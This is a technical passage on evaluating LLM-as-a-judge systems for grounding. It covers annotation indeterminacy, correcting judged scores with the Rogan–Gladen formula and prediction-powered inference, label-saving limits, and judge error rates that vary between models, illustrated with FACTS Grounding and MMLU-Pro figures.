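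On these 159 examples, o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4 against the original labels, where random guessing would score around 50. Seo and colleagues suggest this is because the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently, but the selection method probably matters more. An example could enter this group only if at least one capable model had produced a convincing argument against its label, and o1's judgments are likely to match such arguments. The very low score is therefore not evidence that o1 is bad at ambiguous cases.

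Seo and colleagues removed the ambiguous examples from their final test set. This accounts for roughly half of o1's rise from 72.7 to 85.4, and the corrected labels account for the rest. Removing ambiguous examples makes sense for comparing how often judges make clear mistakes, but not for estimating how many responses are grounded, because real use includes ambiguous responses. After the corrections, 897 of the 1,749 examples were grounded, 693 were ungrounded and 159 were ambiguous. The grounded share is 51% if the ambiguous examples count as ungrounded and 60% if they count as grounded, and further checking would not settle which figure is right.

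*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when annotators must choose a single label for such examples. It calls an example *indeterminate* if the same person could reasonably accept more than one label. Votes do not distinguish this from disagreement between people. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators label a response "grounded" and 40 label it "ungrounded". Perhaps all of them are sure, or perhaps 18 of the 60 thought either label was acceptable and happened to pick "grounded", in which case 58 of the 100 would have accepted "ungrounded". A company that wants to block responses that at least half of readers could reasonably call ungrounded should block this one only in the second case, but the votes are the same in both.

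The alternative is to ask each annotator for a *response set*, which is every label he or she would accept. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can be worked out from single votes only if the instructions tell annotators exactly how to choose when more than one label seems reasonable. Otherwise, infinitely many combinations of response sets fit the same votes.

This affects the choice of judge because models and people may pick differently when both labels seem acceptable. A judge that always picks "ungrounded" in such cases will disagree with annotators who usually pick "grounded", even if its response sets are identical to theirs. Another judge could match the annotators' votes well and still have different response sets. Guerdan and colleagues asked commercial models for both single labels and response sets on 11 rating tasks, including entailment and the factual consistency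 of summaries. The models differed widely in how their single labels related to their response sets.

They then chose the best judge by its agreement with single human labels and checked how well it filtered content or estimated a total. In the final version of the paper, which covers nine models, this judge did as much as 31% worse than the one chosen by response sets. The datasets contained only single human labels, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets, varying how often a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other. The gap was larger when they assumed that this happened more often, and its size for real annotators of grounding is still unknown.

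The simplest fix is to add a "maybe" option and tell annotators to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. FaithBench has a similar "questionable" label, which let Tamber and colleagues report how their judge handled borderline summaries separately from clear errors. For tasks without such an option, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets, then comparing the share of people who would accept each label with the share of the judge's repeated runs that would accept it. If a dataset already has single labels, annotators need to provide both a single label and a response set for only a small part of it. In the simulations, 100 such examples were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with response sets for the whole dataset.

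## Correcting one model's score with labelled examples

Developers can use human labels they trust to correct a judge's scores as well as to evaluate the judge. They can use the labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are enough to estimate the true share of consistent responses from the share the judge marks as consistent. Lee and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, explain how to do this and how much uncertainty it adds. The uncertainty is often so large that developers could learn more by labelling a few dozen of the model's own responses.

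### Working back to the true share

Rearranging the equation for the judged share gives

true share = (judged share + specificity − 1) / J

where J is Youden's J, or sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It first subtracts 1 − specificity, the share of responses that the judge would pass if none were grounded. It then divides by J because the judged share rises by only J points for each point that the true share rises.

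Lee and colleagues' main example is a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, so J is 0.6. This judge passes 30% of the responses if none are grounded and 90% if all are. A model with a true share of 50% gets a judged share of 60%, and one with a true share of 90% gets 84%. The judge overstates true shares below 75% and understates those above. The formula corrects a judged share of 60% to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%.

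If the sensitivity and specificity are estimates, the corrected share has a small bias of its own. Lee and colleagues show that, with only a few labels, this bias becomes smaller than the one the correction removes. By their approximation, about 30 labels are enough even for a judge that is right only 60% of the time on each class. The variance of the corrected share is a much bigger problem than its remaining bias.

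### The variance, term by term

Let p be the judged share among n responses, and θ the corrected share. The judge's specificity is q₀, estimated from m₀ ungrounded examples, and its sensitivity is q₁, estimated from m₁ grounded ones. The variance of the corrected share is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

The first term is the uncertainty from grading only a sample of responses. Developers can make it as small as they like by running the judge on more responses. The second term is the uncertainty about specificity, which matters most when many of the model's responses are ungrounded. The third is the uncertainty about sensitivity, which matters most when many are grounded. Only more human labels can reduce the second and third terms.

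Dividing by J² increases all three. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of 1/J, which is about 1.7 when J is 0.6 and 3.3 when J is 0.3.

A simple 95% interval is the corrected share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Lee and colleagues adjust it for small samples by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class, so that a judge with no observed errors isn't treated as certain to be perfect. They also shift the centre slightly and cut the interval off at 0 and 1. In their simulations with the judge above, 1,000 judged responses and 200 labels, the adjusted interval contained the true share about 95% of the time at each of 21 true shares between 0 and 1. The usual interval around the raw judged share almost never contained the true share, except at a few of those values.

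### How many labels, and from which class

Lee and colleagues report that, for this judge and a judged share of 30%, about 200 labels make the interval narrower than 10 percentage points. However, the formula in their published code gives a width of 13 points with 100 labels from each class, and getting below 10 takes about 360 labels in total. This case is also unusually easy, because the judge would pass 30% of the responses even if none were grounded, so the corrected share is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off at zero. With a judged share of 60%, the corrected share is 50%, none of the interval is cut off, and getting below 10 points takes about 640 labels.

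People could reach the same precision without the judge by labelling about 385 of the model's responses. Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction is the better use of a fixed number of labels, assuming that the judge can grade unlimited responses. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be the better use. At 90%, the correction is more precise only when the true share is between 17% and 83%.

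They then checked seven recent judges on data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. None met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier dataset of the same kind, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

The split between the two classes also affects the width of the interval. For an accurate judge, the best ratio of ungrounded to grounded labels is approximately

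(1/judged share − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)]

For the judge above, this gives 107 ungrounded and 93 grounded labels out of 200 when the judged share is 60%, and 50 ungrounded and 150 grounded when it is 84%. The rule assumes that both error rates are close to zero, which isn't true of this judge. At 84%, minimizing the variance formula directly would give only 29 ungrounded labels. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels per class to estimate the two error rates, then splitting the remaining labels according to the rule.

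Collecting enough examples of both classes is difficult because a response's class is unknown until someone labels it. In a random sample of 200 responses from a model that is 90% grounded, only about 20 will be ungrounded. Picking responses that the judge rejected would yield more ungrounded ones, but it would distort the estimates of sensitivity and specificity unless the estimates were reweighted, as in the audit of claims about YouTube videos.

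The method also works for judges with more than two labels, but it then needs the probability of each verdict for each true label, so the number of error rates grows quickly with the number of labels. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorts 1,000 papers into six grades, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", and tends to avoid the extremes. The judge gave "weak accept" to 312 papers on average, when the true number was 250. The correction brought this down to 265, but the standard error rose from 2.4 to 11.8 papers.

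### One model's score on FACTS Grounding

We applied the correction to the scores of OpenAI's o1-preview, which came last of nine models on the original FACTS Grounding leaderboard. Its scores on the 860 public prompts varied widely between the three judges. Jacovi and colleagues published only the raw scores, and we calculated the other figures below using the counts recovered from the validation of the chosen templates (62 ungrounded and 344 grounded responses).

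| Judge | Raw score | Specificity | Sensitivity | Corrected score | 95% interval | Human labels with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.2% | 43.5% | 94.8% | 33% | 10–56% | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 50.1% | 67.7% | 82.8% | 35% | 19–52% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.3% | 54.8% | 88.7% | 46% | 29–64% | 32 |

Gemini's corrected score is (0.692 + 0.435 − 1) / 0.383, or 33%. The published margin for its raw score is 3.1 points, but the margin for the corrected score is 23 points. For GPT-4o and Claude, the corrected scores have margins of about 17 points.

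The intervals are wide mainly because specificity is estimated from only 62 responses. For Gemini, uncertainty in specificity accounts for 87% of the variance. If Gemini had passed 34 of those responses instead of 35, the corrected score would have been 36% instead of 33%. Even if Gemini graded an unlimited number of o1-preview's responses, the margin would fall only from 23 points to 22.

The last column of the table gives the number of o1-preview's own responses that people would have to label, without a judge, to get an equally narrow interval. Only 16 labels would match the interval from Gemini's 860 verdicts, and about 85 would bring the margin down to 10 points. However, the 406 validation labels can be used to correct the score of every model on the leaderboard, while labels for o1-preview's responses are mostly useful for evaluating o1-preview.

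These corrections assume that the judges make errors on o1-preview's responses at the same rates as on the validation sample. Some evidence supports this assumption. All three judges graded responses to the same prompts, so their corrected scores should agree, and they are closer together than the raw scores. Correction shrinks the gap between Gemini's and GPT-4o's scores from 19 points to 2.

The second validation, in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, is strong evidence against relying on that assumption. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 85% of the ungrounded responses and 99% of the grounded ones. With those rates, o1-preview's corrected score would be minus 119%, because its raw score of 69% is lower than the 85% Gemini would give a model with no grounded responses. GPT-4o's error rates from the same sample give minus 114%. The corrected scores in the table therefore illustrate the method, but 33% is not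 a reliable estimate of o1-preview's true share of grounded responses.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids having to borrow error rates from other responses. People label a random sample of the responses that the developer wants to score, and the judge grades both that sample and the rest. The human-labelled share is then adjusted according to how the judge's verdicts differ between the two groups:

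estimate = human share in labelled sample + λ × (judged share in unlabelled responses − judged share in labelled sample)

The weight λ determines how much the judge's scores affect the estimate. In the original version, λ is 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance.

Suppose people label 200 responses and call 60% of them grounded. The judge, with the same error rates as before, passes 66% of those 200 responses and 63% of another 10,000. The labelled sample seems to contain slightly too many grounded responses by chance, so the estimate should be a little below 60%, by an amount that depends on λ. The margins in the table assume that the true share of grounded responses is 60%.

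| λ | Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human labels alone | 60.0% | ±6.8 |
| 0.63 | PPI++ | 58.1% | ±5.4 |
| 1 | Original prediction-powered inference | 57.0% | ±5.9 |
| 1.67 | Rogan–Gladen | 55.0% | ±8.7 |

The table includes the Rogan–Gladen estimate because it is the same formula with λ equal to 1/J, as Fiedler (2026) proves algebraically in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. In this example, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has the widest margin, wider even than that of the estimate from human labels alone. The three-point difference between the judged shares is mostly chance, and dividing by J magnifies it.

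PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen differ more when the judge is worse. As J approaches zero, λ in PPI++ also approaches zero, so its estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, while the Rogan–Gladen weight grows without limit.

### When the labelled responses are different

Dividing by J makes sense when the two groups have different true shares. Suppose 75% of the labelled responses are grounded but only 50% of the unlabelled ones, perhaps because a better model wrote the labelled ones. The same judge passes 75% of the first group and 60% of the second. The true shares differ by 25 points but the judged shares by only 15, which is 25 multiplied by J (0.6). Original prediction-powered inference subtracts the 15 points from the labelled group's 75% and gives 60%. Rogan–Gladen first divides the 15 by 0.6, so it subtracts 25 points and gives the correct share, 50%.

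Lee and colleagues simulated this kind of shift with the same judge, keeping the true share at 50% and varying the share in the labelled data from 25% to 75%. Of the five methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased. They see this as a major advantage because developers often label a set of examples once and reuse it for new data with a different mix.

The advantage depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, as it did by design in the simulation. Real shifts often change the difficulty of the responses as well as the mix, as happened between the two FACTS validations. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length or style could affect a judge's error rates, and suggest estimating the rates separately for, say, short and long responses and then combining the corrected scores. That would help if length were the cause, but it would divide a small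 number of labels into smaller groups.

Fiedler tested the methods on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, where the true accuracy is known. The judges saw a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option, so "positive" here means correct. The table shows the estimates for Gemma 3 12B on two subjects, with a different judge for each. For this model, the mathematics judge had a J of 0.64 and the biology judge only 0.09.

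| Estimate of Gemma 3's accuracy | Mathematics, judged by Gemma 4 31B | Biology, judged by Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 73.8% | 76.6% |
| Raw judged share | 71.0% (68–74) | 69.9% (66–74) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from another model | 69.0% (62–75) | 24.4% (0–44) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from Gemma 3 | 73.9% (67–81) | 57.5% (0–100) |
| PPI++, labels from Gemma 3 | 74.3% (71–78) | 80.6% (76–86) |

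With a good judge and labelled examples from the model being scored, Rogan–Gladen and PPI++ both came within a point of the true accuracy, and the PPI++ interval was about half as wide. On biology, the Rogan–Gladen estimate for Gemma 3 was 52 points too low when the labelled examples came from another model. This was far worse than the uncorrected share, and the interval excluded the true accuracy. With labelled examples from Gemma 3 itself, the interval included the true accuracy, but only because it covered every possible value.

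These results favor labelling a random sample of the responses to be scored and using PPI++. Developers who have only older labels can use Rogan–Gladen, but they need a reason to believe that the error rates still apply.

### At most twice the labels

Even the best method can save only so many labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best λ, provided that people label a random sample and the verdicts are yes or no. With unlimited verdicts, the judge multiplies the value of the human labels by

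1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ² = θ(1 − θ)J² / [p(1 − p)]

Here θ is the true share, p is the judged share, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the example with 200 labels, ρ² is 0.385 and the factor is 1.63, so the labels and the judge together are worth at most about 325 labels.

The paper's subtitle, "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", refers to a second result. If the judge agrees with people at least half of the time but no more often than the model's responses are correct, ρ² cannot exceed one half and the factor is at most 2. Dorner and colleagues had in mind new models that are better than the judge at the task. For grounding, a judge that labels every response grounded is right as often as responses are grounded, so the limit applies to any judge that is no more accurate than this baseline. On the FACTS validation samples, that was true of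 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in version 1 and of both judges in version 2.

Those judges save far fewer labels than the limit allows. From the recovered counts, the factor is 1.24 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.22 for GPT-4o and 1.20 for Claude. Among the version 2 judges, it is 1.10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.13 for GPT-5. A developer with 100 human labels from the version 2 sample and unlimited verdicts from GPT-5 would have the equivalent of about 113 labels.

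A judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to these savings. If 90% of responses are grounded, a judge that passes 90% of them at random agrees with people 82% of the time, and its estimate of the grounded share is correct on average. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the human labels, so the factor is 1 and the judge saves no labelling. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen at any level of agreement from 50% to just below 100%.

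They also measured the best possible factor on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, where people and GPT-4 compared chatbots' answers. It stayed below 2 except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often far below 2. Earlier studies that applied prediction-powered inference to language models found gains equivalent to at most doubling the number of labels, and rarely to adding more than 50%.

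The limit rises when the judge is considerably more accurate than the model, which can happen if judging is much easier than the task itself. In a more general version of the proof, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can multiply the value of the labels by up to 4. Asking the judge for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped in every comparison on MMLU, although a similar limit of 2 still applied when the judge was weaker than the model. Researchers can also divide the responses into groups and sample from each, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests this rarely did more than double the value of the labels for leading models.

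### Corrected values above 100%

The Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimate below 0 when the judged share is below 1 − specificity, and above 1 when the judged share is above sensitivity. Lee and colleagues' code replaces such estimates with 0 or 1. This is harmless when chance has pushed the estimate just outside the range, but it would turn o1-preview's −119% into a plausible-looking 0%, hiding the clearest sign that the error rates don't apply.

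In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that Lee and colleagues' formula often produced impossible accuracies. They tested seven judges on 2,092 pairs of answers, each consisting of a correct answer and one with a planted error. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to choose the better answer. Li and colleagues applied the formula to each judge's overall accuracy and to its accuracy on four types of error, which gave 35 corrected values. Thirty of these were above 1. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on answers that left out an essential condition, for example, went from 0.95 to 1.74. For 28 of the 30, the whole 95% interval was above 1, so small samples were not the cause.

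Li and colleagues attribute this to having estimated the error rates on the full set of pairs, while the subsets for each type of error were easier. A judge makes fewer mistakes on an easier subset, so using the full set's error rates corrects too much. This probably made the subset values more extreme, but it can't be the whole explanation, because five of the seven judges also had corrected values above 1 on the full set, where the error rates came from the same pairs.

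The more basic problem is that Li and colleagues entered the judge's accuracy into the formula, which is meant to convert the share of responses that a judge passes into the share that deserve to pass. They had already measured the accuracy against known answers, so it needed no correction. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time whether the better answer comes first or second. Its overall accuracy is then 0.8, and the formula gives (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 = 1. Any judge that is equally accurate in both positions gets a 1 on the full set, however good or bad it is, and more than 1 on any subset where it does better than its own average.

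The formula would suit the share of pairs in which the judge chose the first answer. Because every pair appeared in both orders, the first answer was better exactly half of the time, so the formula would have returned 50% for every judge. Li and colleagues sensibly kept the uncorrected accuracies as their main results and treated the corrected ones as a sign that the method had failed.

Some developers only need to know whether a model meets a standard, such as having no more than 10% of its responses ungrounded. For this purpose, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the standard instead of the score. With Lee and colleagues' example judge, a model exactly at the 10% limit would have 0.7 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 16%, of its responses rejected, so the developer tests whether the judge's rejection rate is below 16%. The converted limit always lies between 0 and 100%, but its accuracy depends on the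 estimated error rates. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's rates from the first FACTS validation, the limit would be 9.1%, and with those from the second it would be 2.5%.

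## Comparing several models with one judge

Developers often need to know only which of two models is better grounded, and a less accurate judge seems sufficient for that. A judge that is ten points too strict with both models still ranks them correctly. Collot and colleagues at Meta used this idea to build a rule for choosing judges, which they presented at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. The rule assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model's responses. In May 2026, Fiedler measured those rates separately for two models and found that they can differ widely between models.

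### Why differences shrink by J

The equation for the judged share can be rearranged as

judged share = J × true share + (1 − specificity)

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on two models, the last term is the same for both and disappears when one share is subtracted from the other:

difference in judged shares = J × difference in true shares

A true gap of ten points therefore appears as six points under a judge with a J of 0.6, whatever the two true shares are. Collot and colleagues conclude that developers comparing models should pick the judge with the highest J. They recommend reporting J as balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1) / 2 and so ranks judges in the same order. The rule applies only to judges that grade one response at a time, not to those that choose the better of two.

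The table gives the scores for their example of two judges looking for violations, which made up 8.3% of the sample.

| Judge | F1 for violations | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

The first three scores favor B, but A would preserve 61% of a true difference between two models, and B only 49%.

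### Level, noise and cost

J does not measure how close a judge's reported violation rates are to the true rates. If 5% of one model's responses are violations and 10% of another's, judge A would report 17.6% and 20.6%, and judge B would report 10.0% and 12.4%. A's gap is slightly larger, but its figures are much too high, and B's are closer to the true rates.

A's larger gap also comes with more sampling noise, because a share near 20% varies more from sample to sample than a share near 10%. With separate random samples from the two models, either judge would need about 890 responses per model to rank them correctly 95% of the time, so A's higher J is no advantage here. It helps when violations are more common. For example, at true rates of 20% and 30%, A would need about 300 responses per model and B about 355.

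For rare behaviours, a low false-alarm rate can matter more than a slightly higher J, because false alarms add noise to the comparison. In a second example from Collot and colleagues, judge A finds 25% of the violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of the harmless responses, for a J of 0.225. Judge B finds only 20% of the violations but raises no false alarms, for a J of 0.20. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, but to order two models with violation rates of 10% and 20%, A would need about 590 responses from each model and B about 390.

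One kind of error may also be worse than the other. In the first example, A misses 16 fewer violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, so A is the better judge only if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that some teams will care more about one kind of error, and advise checking the four counts as well as the summary score.

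### A simulation of judge selection

Collot and colleagues tested their rule on 100,000 simulated scenarios. Each had five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three candidate judges that graded a sample of every model's responses. The best judge was the one that ordered the most pairs of models correctly. The researchers then used each metric to choose a judge, based on the judges' results on a separate labelled sample.

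| Metric used to pick the judge | Share of scenarios in which it picked the best one |
|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% |
| Accuracy | 67.5% |
| F1 for violations | 61.7% |

A judge picked at random would be the best one a third of the time. When the judge with the highest balanced accuracy wasn't the best, it was usually only slightly worse. On average, it ordered 3.3 percentage points fewer pairs correctly than the best judge, compared with 6.7 points for the judge with the highest accuracy. Selecting by balanced accuracy also gave the smallest gap whether violations were common or rare in the labelled sample, while the gap for accuracy more than doubled when violations were very rare.

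The main text gives 200 judged responses per model and 800 examples in the labelled sample. The appendix gives 2,000 for both but reports the same results. The discrepancy probably affects the percentages more than the order of the metrics, since balanced accuracy comes first at all the sizes tested in the appendix.

The choice of judges is a bigger limitation. Collot and colleagues drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Half of such judges have a J below zero, so they do worse than guessing and tend to rank models backwards. A metric can do well in this simulation largely by ruling out these judges. Developers usually choose between judges that are all better than guessing, and the simulation doesn't show how much balanced accuracy would help with that choice.

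Each simulated judge also had the same error rates on all five models. Collot and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. They mention that judges can favor their own responses, and they treat detecting such bias as a separate problem.

### When error rates depend on the model

If the judge's error rates differ between models A and B, the difference in judged shares has three parts:

J on B × (true share of A − true share of B)
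+ true share of A × (sensitivity on A − sensitivity on B)
− (1 − true share of A) × (specificity on A − specificity on B)

Only the first part reflects a difference between the models. The other two come from the judge, and grading more responses doesn't reduce them. If 80% of each model's responses are grounded and the judge's sensitivity is three points lower on A than on B, A's judged share will be 2.4 points lower. On the first FACTS Grounding leaderboard, the top two models were 0.2 points apart before filtering. At a true share of 80%, a quarter-point difference in sensitivity would produce that gap.

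A judge's error rate could differ between models for several reasons. It may favor its own responses, as the FACTS judges seemed to by a few points, or reject more of the responses from a model that writes at length. It may also share some models' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The study then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, so this "judge" accepted any wrong answer that matched its own. It tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and to understate that of stronger ones.

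A judge with the same error rates for every model still overstates the scores of weak models and understates those of strong ones, so this pattern alone is not evidence of model-specific error. A judge's extra leniency towards models from its own company is better evidence. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates for each pair of judge and model.

### A lead of 5 points reported as a deficit of 33

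Fiedler did this for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, which tests whether answers are correct rather than grounded. In biology, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma 3. But the judge, Mistral Large, passed 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's, which put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points.

The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, mostly because its sensitivity differed. It passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. With Fiedler's estimated error rates, the true lead contributes +1.8 points to the difference, sensitivity −18.5 and specificity +1.1, for a total of −15.6, close to the observed −12.7.

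Correcting the scores can make this worse. A developer might save money by labelling only the older model's answers and using the resulting error rates in the Rogan–Gladen estimate for both models. The specificity terms then cancel when one corrected score is subtracted from the other, so the correction divides the raw difference by the older model's J. Because J is positive, the difference keeps its wrong sign, and here it goes from −12.7 points to about −33.

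The table shows three of Fiedler's comparisons. Each figure is Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with a 95% interval. The shared correction uses labels for Qwen's answers only. PPI++ uses the same total number of labels, split evenly between the two models, and the separate Rogan–Gladen corrections use twice as many.

| | Biology, judged by Mistral Large | Mathematics, judged by Gemma 4 31B | Engineering, judged by Mistral Large |
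|---|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Raw judged difference | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | +9.3 (+5.6 to +12.8) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) |
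| PPI++, labels from both | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |

In biology, the shared correction's interval lies entirely below zero, so a developer who saw only this result would be confident that the worse model was better. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoid this false confidence, but their interval is too wide to be useful. PPI++ gets the sign right, but its estimate is three times the true lead and its interval narrowly excludes the true value.

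Results were better on mathematics because the judge was much more accurate and its J was nearly the same on both models. The separate corrections and PPI++ came within about a point of the truth. Even so, the raw difference and the shared correction wrongly put Qwen ahead, with intervals that excluded zero. The judge's sensitivity was 87.8% on Gemma 3's answers and 91.9% on Qwen's, and a four-point gap can determine which model appears better when the two are almost tied.

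Some of what Fiedler counts as judge error may come from the question given to the judge. Mistral Large was asked whether the model's reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct option, but the label recorded only whether the final choice was correct. If the judge rejected a correct choice because its reasoning was incomplete, that would count as an error. Both judges had a sensitivity of 74.6% on Gemma 3's biology answers, which is consistent with the cause lying in those answers. Whatever the cause, the effect on the comparison is the same.

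### The same J with different errors

To check whether one correction can serve both models, Fiedler suggests reporting the difference between the judge's two J values, with an interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning that it can't, but an interval that includes zero is weaker evidence that it can, as Fiedler notes and the mathematics result shows.

The check can also fail because J adds sensitivity and specificity, so opposite changes in the two can cancel. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one model's responses, and the reverse on another's, J is 0.6 for both. But if half of each model's responses are grounded, the judge will pass 60% of the first model's responses and 40% of the second's.

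Something like this happened in engineering. The interval for the difference in J ran from −0.25 to +0.04, so it did not clearly show a difference. But Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's (interval 7 to 25 points). Specificity mattered more than sensitivity because about 60% of the engineering answers were wrong. The judge passed many more of Gemma 3's wrong answers, which inflated Gemma 3's true lead of 1.2 points to 9.3. The shared correction then raised it to 20.8.

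A raw difference can also be right by luck. In law, Mistral Large passed 72.3% of Gemma 3's answers and 69.8% of Qwen's, a difference of 2.5 points. The true accuracies were only 33.4% and 30.8%, a difference of 2.6 points. The judge's J was below 0.2 on both models, so if it had made errors at the same rates on both, the raw difference should have been about half a point.

### Labelling every model in the comparison

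Fiedler advises labeling examples from each model in the comparison and reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals. If J is low or differs clearly between the models, the developer should make a weaker claim instead of switching to whichever correction gives the most convenient result. Because both models answered the same questions, intervals for the difference between them should be computed by resampling each question together with both answers.

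Checking whether the error rates match requires labels for every model, which undoes much of the reduction in labeling that made a shared correction attractive. Fiedler suggests that once a judge's error rates have proved stable across a set of models, later comparisons between those models can reuse the rates. But most new comparisons involve a new model, and no one has checked whether the rates hold for it.

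The check also needs many labels. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, estimates that detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 30% takes 292 examples of the relevant class from each model. If one response in five is ungrounded, finding 292 ungrounded responses means labelling about 1,460 per model. With that many labels, developers could estimate the difference between the models directly and use the judge only to narrow the confidence interval.

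Crayton recommends checking the measured difference between conditions directly against reference labels. The study compared how often six models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists under different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer had an F1 of 0.916 across all prompts, but the share of acceptable responses it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 48 responses per prompt, that range could partly be due to chance. Crayton therefore had 300 matched cases labelled, each with the same model and question under several prompts. Measured by the scorer, prompts that expressed certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. Measured by the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points.

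These two results differed by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8), so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the reference labels came from another language model, so the study shows that two automatic graders disagree about the effect, but not which one is right. Epidemiologists have known since the 1950s that a test distorts the comparison between two groups when its error rates differ between them.

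### Model-specific errors in grounding

Few validations of grounding judges report errors separately for each model, so there is less evidence on whether error rates differ between models than there is for judges of correct answers. FACTS Grounding provides indirect evidence that they do. In version 2, o3 and o4 mini scored lower than would be possible if the judges had made errors at the rates measured in validation, so the judges' error rates on at least some models' responses must have differed from those on the validation sample.

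Selvam and Ghosh (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Eval-Pair Matrix*. They took 300 questions, each with a set of source passages, and changed one fact throughout each set. In one set, a 48% rise in basketball attendance became a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, then all three judged every answer against the original passages. An answer that repeated the 35% figure was ungrounded. The J values below are calculated from the published counts.

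| Judge | J on GPT-5.4's answers | J on Grok 4.3's answers | J on Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

All three judges had their lowest J on Grok's answers. About 47% of Grok's answers and 42% of GPT-5.4's were labeled grounded, but every judge passed a larger share of GPT-5.4's answers. For example, GPT-5.4 as a judge passed 52% of its own answers and 43% of Grok's.

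The labels probably explain much of this. They record only whether an answer adopted the planted error, while the judges looked for any error. Grok declined to answer about a quarter of the questions, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.4, and the judges flagged roughly a third of all refusals. A person reviewed 25 flagged answers that had avoided the planted error and found a different real error in 22 of them and no clear false alarms. The judges may therefore have ordered the two models correctly.

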